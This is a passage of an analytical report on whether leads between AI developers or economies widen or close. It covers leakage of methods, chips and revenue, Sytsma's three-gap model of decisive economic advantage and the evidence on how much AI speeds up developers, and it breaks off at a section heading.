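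These equations represent AI assistance as faster algorithmic progress. If it doubles the pace for everyone, the lag grows by about four months a year instead of six, but if it does so only for the leader, the lag grows by seven and a half. The gap in loss goes to zero in either case.

Much of the disagreement between the two sides is over the assumption that followers get all the algorithmic gains. Fogelson and colleagues accept that secrecy could slow followers substantially. They argue that the gap would still close eventually as long as some progress is shared, but that could take a long time. With an older estimate of how loss falls with computing power, even the peak of the gap comes after about ten years instead of three.

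Whether the measure has a ceiling matters even more. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap always closes on a measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right. If there is no ceiling, the gap closes only when the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power (given some conditions on how smoothly the score grows). Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise roughly with the logarithm of computing power, which is too fast for the gap to close. On that index, the gap between the two developers would grow by the same number of points every year.

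A small difference in error rate can also make a large difference in usefulness. Suppose one model gets one step in a hundred wrong and another gets one in a thousand wrong, a difference of less than a percentage point. If a task fails at the first mistake, the weaker model has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, and the stronger model one of about 690. For a company that wants its AI to carry out research projects lasting weeks, the length of task each model can finish is probably the relevant comparison. In chess, a better program no longer helps against people, because any cheap phone can now beat the world champion, but it still helps against other programs.

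Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result holds for newer training methods. Their equations describe a model learning to predict a fixed body of human text, which limits how much it can learn. Leading developers now also train on practice tasks and on material their models have generated, which may have no comparable limit.

Gundlach and colleagues' data are mixed too. Among models that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text), the best had been catching up quickly with the best models at any price. But the gap had been widest in 2023 and 2024, which doesn't match what they predicted from training budgets. Leaders also sell cheap models, so the comparison is weak evidence that a poorer developer could have made them. When they used a model's size as a rough stand-in for its training budget, the gap looked constant or growing.

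It would count against this view if developers on fixed budgets stayed just as far behind on an old test for many years after the predicted peak. A short, steady lag, like the four months that Epoch AI reports for open-weight models, doesn't support the view, because a developer on a fixed budget should fall further behind every year. More likely, the developers of those models are also spending more every year.

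## The view that computing power and money decide the gap

A follower that spends more every year can avoid falling further behind the leader even if nothing leaks to it. The third view is that spending explains most of the gap. On this view, the developer with the most chips gets the best models, with or without automated researchers, and AI assistance multiplies its existing advantage in chips. A follower that caught up in chips should therefore catch up in capability.

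Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes the fullest case for this view. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Epoch AI considers whether followers can make up this difference by using their chips more efficiently.

### Why efficiency may not make up for chips

A more efficient method closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both adopt a method that halves the cost of training, each can do twice as much training, but the leader still has ten times as many chips. Epoch AI applies this test to each way a follower might economise.

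The follower could invent better methods. A shortage of chips pushes researchers towards risky ideas that might save a lot of computing power, while a leader may stick to what it knows because a failed training run costs it many times more. But developing new methods also takes chips. Most of the computing power that AI companies pay for goes to experiments, such as checking whether a method still works in larger runs. Some methods, like the Transformer, also have a bigger advantage at larger scale, so a follower that can afford only small tests might not notice how good they are.

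Skilled people also tend to go where the pay is higher. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for purchasing power, the American salaries are still about twice as high. Epoch AI guesses that pay is part of why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Rich companies also have the better research record. Google and OpenAI developed modern Transformer-based language models, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size, and the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But such ideas may not have needed many chips, which weakens this evidence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, apparently thinks that exploratory research needs very few chips. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's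 fundraising meeting*, which he has not confirmed, he tells investors that it needs ideas.

Epoch AI doubts that copying methods does much to help followers catch up, because leaders copy too. It thinks that training on the outputs of leaders' models probably reduces a tenfold disadvantage severalfold. It still concludes that followers with a tenth of the chips probably can't compete at the top, though a big algorithmic breakthrough could change that.

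A rough calculation converts the tenfold disadvantage into months. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, so a follower with a tenth of it has as much as OpenAI had about 1.7 years ago (log 10 / log 4). If progress depended only on computing power, the follower would lag by about 20 months. If better algorithms also multiply efficiency by 2.8 each year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues use, and the follower gets them all immediately, the lag falls to about 11 months.

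Open-weight models trail by four months on average, which at these growth rates corresponds to a disadvantage of only about 1.6-fold in the first case and 2.2-fold in the second. Either the developers of the best open-weight models have far more than a tenth of the leader's chips, or they make up a factor of four to six in some other way. A factor that large is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate for training on leaders' outputs, but it would mean that chips explain the lag only after a very large correction.

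### What AI assistance adds to an advantage in chips

Epoch AI calls AI research assistance a "wildcard" because leading companies can run more copies of the best models on their own research than their competitors can, which could widen the capability gap even if the ratio of chips stays fixed. In April 2026 it thought the effect was perhaps noticeable but not major, and expected that to change within a few years.

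Redwood Research's exponent for labour, 0.55, gives an idea of how large the effect could become. Suppose that doubling both labour and experiment compute doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, so that the exponent for experiment compute is 0.45. A leader with ten times the follower's chips and an equally good human staff would then progress 10^0.45 ≈ 2.8 times as fast. If AI did all the research, the leader would also have ten times the labour and would progress ten times as fast.

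A better model adds less in this calculation. If the leader's model did 1.5 times as much research per chip as the follower's, the factor would rise from 10 to about 12.5. So someone who expects full automation can still think chips matter more than access to the best model. Access to the best model matters more if the follower's model is too weak to do some kinds of research at all, because extra copies of it would not help much.

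### Better models bring in money for chips

Leaders can sell access to a better model, use the revenue to rent more computing power, and build the next model with it. Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending* quotes a blog post in which OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, summed this up as "Revenue funds the next leap".

Anthropic went through this loop very quickly in 2026. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Demand for its agents Claude Code and Cowork surprised the company, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, and it scrambled to find chips. It rented an entire data centre, and part of another, from its rival xAI for up to $15 billion a year, more than it had spent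 on all its computing power in 2025.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, nearly twelve times what it was a year earlier (Yu, 2026, *Claude's growth surges, but US$895 billion compute burden clouds Anthropic IPO*). It spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the same quarter. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that this spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

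Followers have much less money and computing power. The table compares American and Chinese resources. The revenue figures come from EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026), the investment figures from Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, and the shares of computing power from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The last row, from Epoch AI's study of the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, measures chips by the number of Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, that would provide the same computing power.

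| Measure | American | Chinese | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised AI revenue, 2026 | $105 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic) | $11 billion (six developers) | 10 |
| Investment in AI infrastructure, 2026 | About $800 billion | $139 billion | 6 |
| Share of the world's AI computing power added since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | 7 |
| Chips produced in 2026, in H100 equivalents | 23 million (Nvidia) | 0.88 million (Huawei) | 26 |

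The last row overstates the Chinese disadvantage, because Chinese companies also buy Nvidia chips, smuggle them in and use data centres abroad.

The loop has not yet moved the leaders much further ahead in relative terms. 虎嗅网's *从40亿到130亿美元，中国大模型这波增长，可能和你想得不一样* (2026), a Chinese article on the industry's revenue, puts the main Chinese developers' annualised revenue at $4 billion in December 2025 and nearly $13 billion by about the end of August. (It seems to count more broadly than the estimate in the table.) OpenAI and Anthropic went from $30 billion to $105 billion over roughly the same period, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. Their combined revenue went from 7.5 times that of the Chinese developers to about 8 times, while the difference in dollars more than tripled.

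Followers that publish their models' weights also lose much of the revenue, since anyone with chips can sell access to an open-weight model. 张 reports in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* that within a day of Zhipu AI releasing GLM 5.3 Flash in August 2026, twelve other companies were selling it on the marketplace OpenRouter. Zhipu's share of the model's traffic there fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days, even though total use of the model grew. By one estimate in the same article, DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

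Investors can fund spending that revenue doesn't cover. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* reports that Anthropic, MiniMax and Zhipu all spent two to three times what they earned, so outside money was paying for a large part of the chips in both countries. But investors have to believe that the revenue will come. Rhodium Group thinks continued expansion in China probably depends on the stock market, and expects state money to go mainly to chipmakers rather than model developers.

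The leader could run short of money too. Anthropic has made $900.9 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing capacity, EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About half falls due by the end of 2030. That is over $100 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annualised revenue in October. If growth stalls, these contracts become hard to pay for, and a follower with smaller commitments might narrow the gap.

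Even a leader with enough money may run out of chips to rent. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple the amount they use every year, while the world total triples. Within five years they would be using about 80% of the total. After that they could not grow much faster than the chip industry, and a follower whose supply grew at the same rate would stop falling further behind in chips.

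### How much of the loop depends on AI-assisted research

The commercial loop can run without AI-assisted research. Even if people did all the work of making a better model, the developer could still sell it and buy more chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, mostly before anyone thought AI was speeding up research much.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), Todd estimates the labour uplift at Anthropic at about 1.6 times, well below the fourfold gain its staff reported. He expects this to speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times. If a leader had that advantage and its follower had no AI help, the lag would grow by about 2.4 months a year. If progress were twice as fast, roughly the factor METR measured at Anthropic in October, the lag would grow by a full year every year. Real followers use AI too,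 so these figures are upper limits. Still, they suggest that AI assistance was a minor part of the loop in spring but may soon become a larger one.

The two effects are also hard to separate, because customers pay mostly for the same abilities that help with research. A model that writes good code brings in money from programmers and speeds up its developer's experiments. When Anthropic's sales and its models improve together, either effect could be the cause.

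Anthropic's rise counts against the view that chips come first. It reportedly spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in both 2024 and 2025. Yet by late summer 2026 it was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with OpenAI's $40 billion, and was using the money to catch up in chips. Perhaps good decisions about what to build can overcome a twofold disadvantage in computing power, but they might not overcome a tenfold one.

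### Doing more with fewer chips

DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that scarcity has made efficient. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, took 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. Its figure for OpenAI's earlier o1 is ten times higher, but that is a guess, and OpenAI had already shown that such models worked before R1 was released. Epoch AI also thinks many claims about R1's low cost are exaggerated.

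According to the unconfirmed transcript, Liang believes that Chinese companies have a lasting cost advantage because American ones have never had to learn to economise. Such an advantage would pass Epoch AI's test, since it helps only the follower. But it lasts only while the leaders don't economise, and Anthropic's chip shortage in 2026 gives them a reason to start.

Liang does not seem to think efficiency is enough. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports minutes in which Liang attributes every difference from American companies, including talent, to computing power. According to the minutes, DeepSeek is 12 to 18 months behind, with about a twentieth of the leaders' computing power. Liang was speaking to investors, so he had a reason to present money as the problem. The one-twentieth figure is also hard to reconcile with another in the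 minutes, which is that DeepSeek has the equivalent of 20,000 Nvidia chips from the H100's family. That would be closer to an eightieth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

DeepSeek, the standard example of a developer managing without much money, relied on Liang's own money until 2026, when it raised $7.4 billion. It reportedly raised another $15.9 billion in October, according to Sacra, which tracks private companies.

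A follower can also devote a larger share of its chips to research. 张 reports that DeepSeek uses over 70% of its computing power for training models instead of serving customers, while OpenAI used about half of its own for research and training in 2025. With those shares, a follower with a tenth of the leader's total computing power would have about a seventh of the leader's computing power for research.

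### Export controls can move the ratio either way

The number of chips Chinese developers can get depends on US export controls as well as money. Rhodium Group found that Tencent's investment fell during 2025 because the company had trouble getting chips. Chinese replacements are weaker and scarce. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, the total computing power of the chips it produces could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Using Huawei chips also delayed the training of a DeepSeek model, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

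But smugglers evade the controls, and governments can relax them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced it would approve sales of Nvidia's H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip ever approved for China. Shipments began in August 2026. Rhodium Group expects Chinese investment in AI infrastructure to double this year and grow by another 39% in 2027, though it warns that new tensions could cut off the supply again.

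### Telling this view from the compounding view

The leading developer usually has both more chips and better models. It should stay ahead under either view, so its lead doesn't show which view is right. A better test would compare two developers with equal computing power and money, only one of which can use a strong model for its research. The developer without the model should fall further behind if AI assistance compounds, but the gap should stay roughly constant if resources decide it.

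Anthropic and Meta had roughly equal computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s and Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million, with ranges that overlap widely. Anthropic had the better models, and Meta was spending heavily to catch up. This comparison is a poor test of whether computing power decides the gap, because Meta could pay to use other companies' models, it had only recently made this work a priority, and Anthropic's computing power has grown a great deal since.

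Google DeepMind probably had more computing power than Anthropic at the end of 2025 but looked weaker at agentic coding in May 2026. If it keeps its computing advantage and still falls more months behind, resources can't be the main explanation.

Changes over time may be more informative than comparisons between companies. Suppose the H200 shipments continue while American companies make it harder for Chinese companies to use their models. The Chinese lag should shrink if chips matter most, and grow if access to strong models matters most. In late November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, but attributed this to both export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A growing lag fits either view as long as the US tightens both restrictions at once.

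## A two-party model of when leads widen or close

Self-improving AI, leaks and money can all affect the same race at once, so working out which has the most influence takes a model that includes all three. Sytsma (2026) built one for the research organisation RAND in *Decisive Economic Advantage*. The two parties are whole economies, a leader and a follower, and each could be a single country or a group of allies. Sytsma asks when a temporary lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can, turns into a lead in income that the follower can no longer reverse. He calls this a decisive economic advantage.

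The model therefore applies to AI laboratories only indirectly. A company's revenue corresponds to an economy's income, but a company can also spend investors' money. Sytsma leaves out war, alliances and AI that escapes its owners' control, and he doesn't claim that a much richer economy could force its will on a poorer one.

### Three gaps and what moves them

Sytsma tracks three gaps between leader and follower. The technology gap, Δx, concerns how productive each economy's technology is. The deployment gap, Δz, concerns how much AI work each economy puts to use, and the hardware gap, Δh, concerns the chips, data centres and power available to run it. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means they are level, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. The gaps change over time as follows:

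dΔx/dt = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

The first equation has a "min" because an economy learns only from AI that it runs. If the leader wants to use far more AI than the follower but has only slightly more hardware, only the hardware gap counts. The τ term in the second equation then pulls the deployment gap back towards the hardware gap.

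The income gap, Δy, equals 0.3 times the gap in capital per person plus 0.7 times the sum of Δx and Δz. If investors respond quickly to higher productivity, capital catches up with income and the formula reduces to Δy = Δx + Δz.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range Sytsma tried |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | The same for the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 |
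| λh | The same for the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use of AI improves the leader's technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens the leader's use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much higher income adds to the leader's hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly scarce hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |

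People who expect AI assistance to make leads compound are in effect assuming that λx is positive, while those who expect followers to keep pace are assuming it is well below zero. People who think computing power and money decide the gap emphasize μ, the rate at which income turns into hardware.

The head start lasts between three months and two years, then fades. After that, only the gaps' effects on each other can sustain them.

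### Three ways for a lead to widen

On its own, the technology gap changes each year by λx times its size. λx combines two opposing effects. Technology spreads to the follower, which shrinks the gap, and better AI helps the leader's researchers, which widens it. If spreading is stronger, λx is negative and the gap shrinks, halving in five years at a value of −0.14. If the help to research is stronger, λx is positive and the gap grows without limit, doubling every 17 months at the top of Sytsma's range. Deployment can only add to the technology gap, so any positive λx makes the lead grow without limit too, however quickly the other two gaps fade.

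A lead can also widen when λx is negative. Suppose the head start is over and hardware is plentiful. A deployment gap of 1 adds β to the technology gap each year, while spreading removes a fraction |λx| of whatever gap there is. The two balance when the technology gap reaches β/|λx|. By the same reasoning, a technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of ρ/|λz|. One trip round this loop therefore multiplies a gap by βρ/(|λx||λz|). If that number is above 1, each gap sustains a larger version of itself and both keep growing. The condition for divergence is

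βρ > λx × λz,

where the right-hand side is positive because both factors are negative. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. The leader uses more AI, learns from using it, builds better AI and so finds more uses for it.

When hardware is scarce, extra demand for AI doesn't help the leader, and its hardware takes the place of its deployment. The technology gap now settles at β/|λx| times the hardware gap. Higher income buys more hardware, and with quick investment the income gap is Δx + Δh, so the hardware gap changes by μΔx + (λh + μ)Δh each year. It settles at μ/|λh + μ| times the technology gap. Multiplying the two ratios as before gives

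βμ > λx × (λh + μ).

(This assumes that μ is smaller than |λh|, as it is throughout Sytsma's ranges. Otherwise the hardware gap would grow by itself.) So a hardware shortage slows the leader down but does not always help the follower. If the leader is rich enough to keep buying hardware, the shortage also keeps the follower out of the hardware market.

Sytsma gives parameters for a few typical cases, and his "stable gap" case shows how much hardware matters. All three λs are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With ample hardware, the first condition compares 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 with 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. The loop term is much larger, so the gaps widen, doubling about every five years. With scarce hardware, the second condition compares 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 with 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015, so the lead closes. But it halves only about every thirty years, so the gap looks stable over the two decades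 Sytsma simulates.

Hardware can't stay ample in this example. As the gaps grow, the deployment gap becomes more than three times the hardware gap, so hardware becomes scarce and the lead starts to shrink. Once hardware is scarce, whether the lead widens or shrinks depends on how much the leader reinvests. If μ were 0.065 instead of 0.05, the lead would widen.

That is a small change, and AI companies are probably far beyond it. Sytsma chose his range for μ to represent economies that put an extra 0.3% to 10% of their output into AI hardware each year. Anthropic spent more than half of its third-quarter revenue on computing power and infrastructure. If the model applies literally to companies, the hardware loop is much stronger between them than between countries. But a follower with generous investors can buy chips without earning the money first, which weakens the link between income and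 hardware that the loop depends on.

### What the simulations gave

Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn uniformly at random from the ranges in the table. The runs cover head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, each with fast and with slow investment, and follow the two economies for 20 years.

Only 20% to 24% of the runs converge, depending on the head start and the speed of investment. In 39% to 62%, the leader's income reaches a hundred times the follower's by year 20. To reach that ratio from equality, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's for two decades. The remaining runs technically diverge, but the leader ends them only about 30% richer on average.

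A longer head start makes extreme outcomes more common but has almost no effect on the share of runs that converge. With fast investment, 46% of runs reach the hundredfold mark after a three-month head start and 62% after a two-year head start. The equations are linear as long as hardware doesn't switch between ample and scarce, so doubling all the initial gaps doubles all the later ones. A larger initial lead therefore reaches any given size sooner, but it doesn't turn a shrinking gap into a growing one.

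Slow investment delays the effect on income in a similar way. A sudden 10% lead in technology raises income by about 7% immediately, and the other 3% arrives as capital builds up, half of it within 8 to 14 years. The technology gap itself keeps growing or shrinking as before.

Technology is self-reinforcing, meaning λx is positive, in 96% of the runs that reach a hundredfold gap. In the other 82, the leader reached that gap through the hardware loop 80 times and through the development flywheel twice. Sytsma's newsletter summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years when technology reinforces itself, with a few runs taking only three, and about 14.5 years when it doesn't.

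Sytsma's ranges make learning from use very strong, even though the flywheel succeeds only twice. With ample hardware, the flywheel condition holds for about 86% of possible draws in which λx is negative. The flywheel rarely succeeds because hardware nearly always becomes scarce first, as in the stable-gap example. "Scarce" has an unusual meaning here because the model contains no absolute amounts of hardware. If both economies had equal numbers of chips, and far more than they could use, the leader would still count as short of hardware as soon as it wanted to deploy more AI than the follower.

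### Why late intervention fails in the model

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could save itself by acting late. In each hundredfold run, he went back to the moment when the leader first became five times as rich as the follower, changed some parameters to represent a policy, and ran the model forward again.

One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its research and construction. Its strong form prevents the hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12% of the runs with it. In the runs with self-reinforcing technology, the policy typically delays the gap by about a year. The other policy, "ecosystem containment", keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. It prevents 19% of the hundredfold gaps in runs without self-reinforcing technology and fewer than 1% in runs with it.

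Strong denial works better when it starts earlier, and it avoids about a quarter of the self-reinforcing cases if the follower begins while the gap is still small. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than force, and that a follower that waits for proof may act too late.

The conclusion about self-reinforcing technology follows mostly from how he defined the policies. Medium-strength denial lowers λx by 0.04, and strong denial, the strongest policy in the set, lowers it by 0.06. In a run where λx is 0.30, strong denial lowers it only to 0.24, so the technology gap keeps reinforcing itself almost as fast as before. Only about one in eight positive draws is small enough for a cut of 0.06 to turn it negative.

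Both policies also work by holding back the leader or its market. Neither represents a follower that gets better at copying, which is how followers have usually closed gaps. A follower that steals the leader's model, as DeepCent does in *AI 2027*, or rents it for its own research might lower λx by much more than 0.06. The simulations are evidence that mild restrictions come too late once a strong feedback loop is running, but they provide little evidence about whether a follower could catch up by other means.

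### How much rests on λx

Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the draws are positive. Every run with a positive λx diverges, whatever the other parameters are. Splitting his results by the sign of λx, using the expected number of draws on each side of zero, gives a very different picture from the overall averages.

| | λx positive | λx negative |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of runs | 2,500 | 1,500 |
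| Share that converge | None | About 56% |
| Share that reach a hundredfold income gap | About 78% | About 5% |

The right-hand column covers runs in which technology spreads faster than it reinforces itself, where most leads close and extreme ones are rare, while the left-hand column covers runs in which reinforcement is faster. If half as many draws had been positive, the share of all runs reaching a hundredfold gap would have been roughly 28% instead of 51%. Sytsma writes in the summary that "Decisive dynamics do not require exceptional assumptions", but 96% of the extreme cases require technology that keeps reinforcing itself for twenty years, and the choice of range made that assumption common.

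Where does the upper limit of 0.50 come from? Sytsma began with Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which offers as a "ballpark figure" that fully automated research might cut the doubling time of AI software efficiency from six months to one or two. A six-month doubling time is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in logarithms. Sytsma assumed that automation makes progress four times as fast, that only the leader has it, that half of software progress matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after rivals have copied what they can. The result is

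0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53,

which he rounded down to 0.50.

The figure of a quarter is an assumption, and the compounding and leakage views disagree about how much of the speed-up stays with the leader. If only a twentieth stayed, the upper limit would be about 0.1 and roughly a quarter of the draws would be positive. If all of it stayed, the limit would be 2.1 and nearly nine draws in ten would be positive. The simulations therefore can't show whether gains leak fast enough to keep followers close, because their results depend on a guess about leakage.

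The calculation also doesn't match how the model uses λx. It estimates how much faster the leader's technology improves than the follower's, which is a fixed amount added to the gap each year. In the model, λx multiplies the gap, so a leader that is twice as far ahead pulls away twice as fast. The two agree only when the gap is 1, meaning the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. At larger gaps, the model speeds up the leader more than the calculation supports, and the excess grows with the gap.

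A positive λx may also not last for twenty years. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares how strongly better AI raises research productivity with how quickly further research gets harder. As long as the first effect is larger, each improvement leads to a bigger one. But if research keeps getting harder within a given approach to AI, the second eventually overtakes the first, and the amplification stops until somebody finds a new approach. In one of the paper's illustrative scenarios, it stops well before AI reaches human level.

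An ending like this changes Sytsma's result a great deal. In an example with invented values that covers only the technology gap, a λx of 0.3 for twenty years makes the gap about 400 times its original size. If λx is instead 0.3 for five years and −0.15 afterwards, the gap grows 4.5-fold, then shrinks to less than half its original size by year 20.

Sytsma acknowledges that the linear equations are a simplification. He notes that if followers closed gaps more quickly the further behind they were, some diverging leads would close and the others would level off at a very large but finite size. In Barro and Sala-i-Martin's work, copying gets cheaper the further behind a follower is, which gives some reason to expect this faster catch-up.

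These objections don't change the conditions for divergence, which hold whatever ranges one prefers. The conditions imply that self-improving AI is enough for a lead to widen but isn't necessary. An economy that earns more, buys more hardware and learns from using it can pull away even while its technology leaks to the follower. Leakage closes a lead only if it is fast compared with the feedback loops that widen the lead, and whether it is fast enough has to be measured.

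### A model with much faster catching up

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines what would happen if two rival powers agreed to pause AI development. In its model, the follower improves through its own research and also closes a fixed share of the capability gap each month by learning from the leader. Gan sets that share at 10.6%, which is about 1.28 a year in the units of λx, compared with 0.30 for the fastest closing rate in Sytsma's range. If nothing else affected the gap, it would halve in six and a half months at Gan's rate and in 28 months at Sytsma's fastest.

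At Gan's rate, the lead in the stable-gap example closes even when hardware is ample, because the flywheel's 0.08 is less than 1.28 × 0.15 = 0.19.

Gan's rate is probably closer to the truth for AI developers than Sytsma's. A follower that only copied a steadily improving leader would settle about nine months behind at Gan's rate and 40 months behind at Sytsma's fastest. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Their developers also do their own research, which shortens the lag, but at Sytsma's rates nearly all of their progress would have to come from that research. His slower rates may well be right for national economies, because a whole economy takes much longer than a laboratory to adopt a new method.

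Gan's figure, which isn't a measurement either, comes from two judgements by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, that the follower is about six months behind and that it would need about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. The second number is larger because a follower has less left to copy as it approaches a stationary leader, and must close the last of the gap through its own research. Gan infers from these numbers that copying supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. That share is quite sensitive to the lag. In a simpler version of the calculation, with a constant pace of research, a four-month lag implies a share of 94% and an eight-month lag implies 58%.

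### Gaps that grow while the lag stays the same

Gan distinguishes the capability gap, the lag and the time needed to catch a leader that has stopped. Sytsma's model includes only gaps, which don't determine the lag. Suppose the two economies start level and, after 20 years of steady growth, the leader is a hundred times richer than the follower. Sytsma's equations describe this equally well whether the follower's income grew by 3% a year or doubled every year. At 3% a year, the follower is now nearly 18 years behind, because the leader passed the follower's present level in the third year. If the follower's income doubled every year, it is only five years behind.

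λx can be positive even when the leader has no advantage that the follower lacks. If each economy's technology improves at a rate of λx times its own level, with the same λx for both, the gap between them grows at λx times its own size, as in Sytsma's first equation when deployment plays no part. But both economies are on the same accelerating path, so the time lag between them never changes.

In the most extreme runs, the follower's lag in time probably grows. If the lag stayed constant at a few months, a leader could become a hundred times richer than the follower only by multiplying its income a hundredfold in those few months, which is hard to believe of a whole economy. The milder runs are more ambiguous, and for many of the leads that Sytsma counts as diverging, the lag may not grow at all.

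Leaks can also speed up the whole field, an effect that a model tracking only the differences between developers leaves out. Burtsev compares a group of laboratories that keep their discoveries to themselves with a group that shares them. In the closed group, only the leader's AI is strong enough, and just barely, to sustain its own acceleration, and the gaps between laboratories gradually widen. In the open group, no laboratory could sustain acceleration alone, but shared improvements speed up all of them. With Burtsev's illustrative numbers, the first laboratory to reach superhuman AI takes about 12.6 years in the open group and 16.5 in the closed one, even though the open group puts 20% less effort into research.

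## How much AI speeds up individual developers and researchers

Any model of the race between AI developers depends on how much AI helps with research, and so far modelers have mostly guessed at this. The effect is easiest to measure in one person's work, but even there published estimates range from a 16% loss of speed to a fourfold gain.

Some of that spread comes from the choice of measure. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the research on AI coding assistants and counted 187 different measures of productivity or closely related concepts. A typical study uses five. Studies can measure productivity by time per task, lines of code or programmers' own opinions, and one of these can improve without the others.

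### The first trials

Early coding assistants suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui et al., 2026) combined three field experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company each gave such a tool to a random subset of their developers. Across 4,867 developers, the tool raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. The standard error is 10 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 6% to 46%. Borg (2025) timed people on tasks in late 2024 and found a median improvement of about 31% with AI, and about 60% for participants who were highly skilled with it.

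Counting completed tasks can mislead, because a developer with AI may simply split the same work into more tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, avoided this problem in a trial for METR by having developers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI on it. The trial also avoided laboratory exercises, such as a well-known one in which programmers with an AI assistant were 56% faster at writing a basic web server, a task that probably resembles much of a model's training data.

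The 16 developers in METR's study had contributed to their open-source projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

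The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it. Beforehand, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

Sixteen people is a small sample, and the confidence interval for the increase in task time runs from 2% to 39%. The setting was also hard for AI because the developers knew their code very well and the projects had strict standards. The models are long out of date. However, the developers overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. That result still matters because many of the newer estimates also rely on how much time people feel they save.

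### Why METR could not repeat the trial

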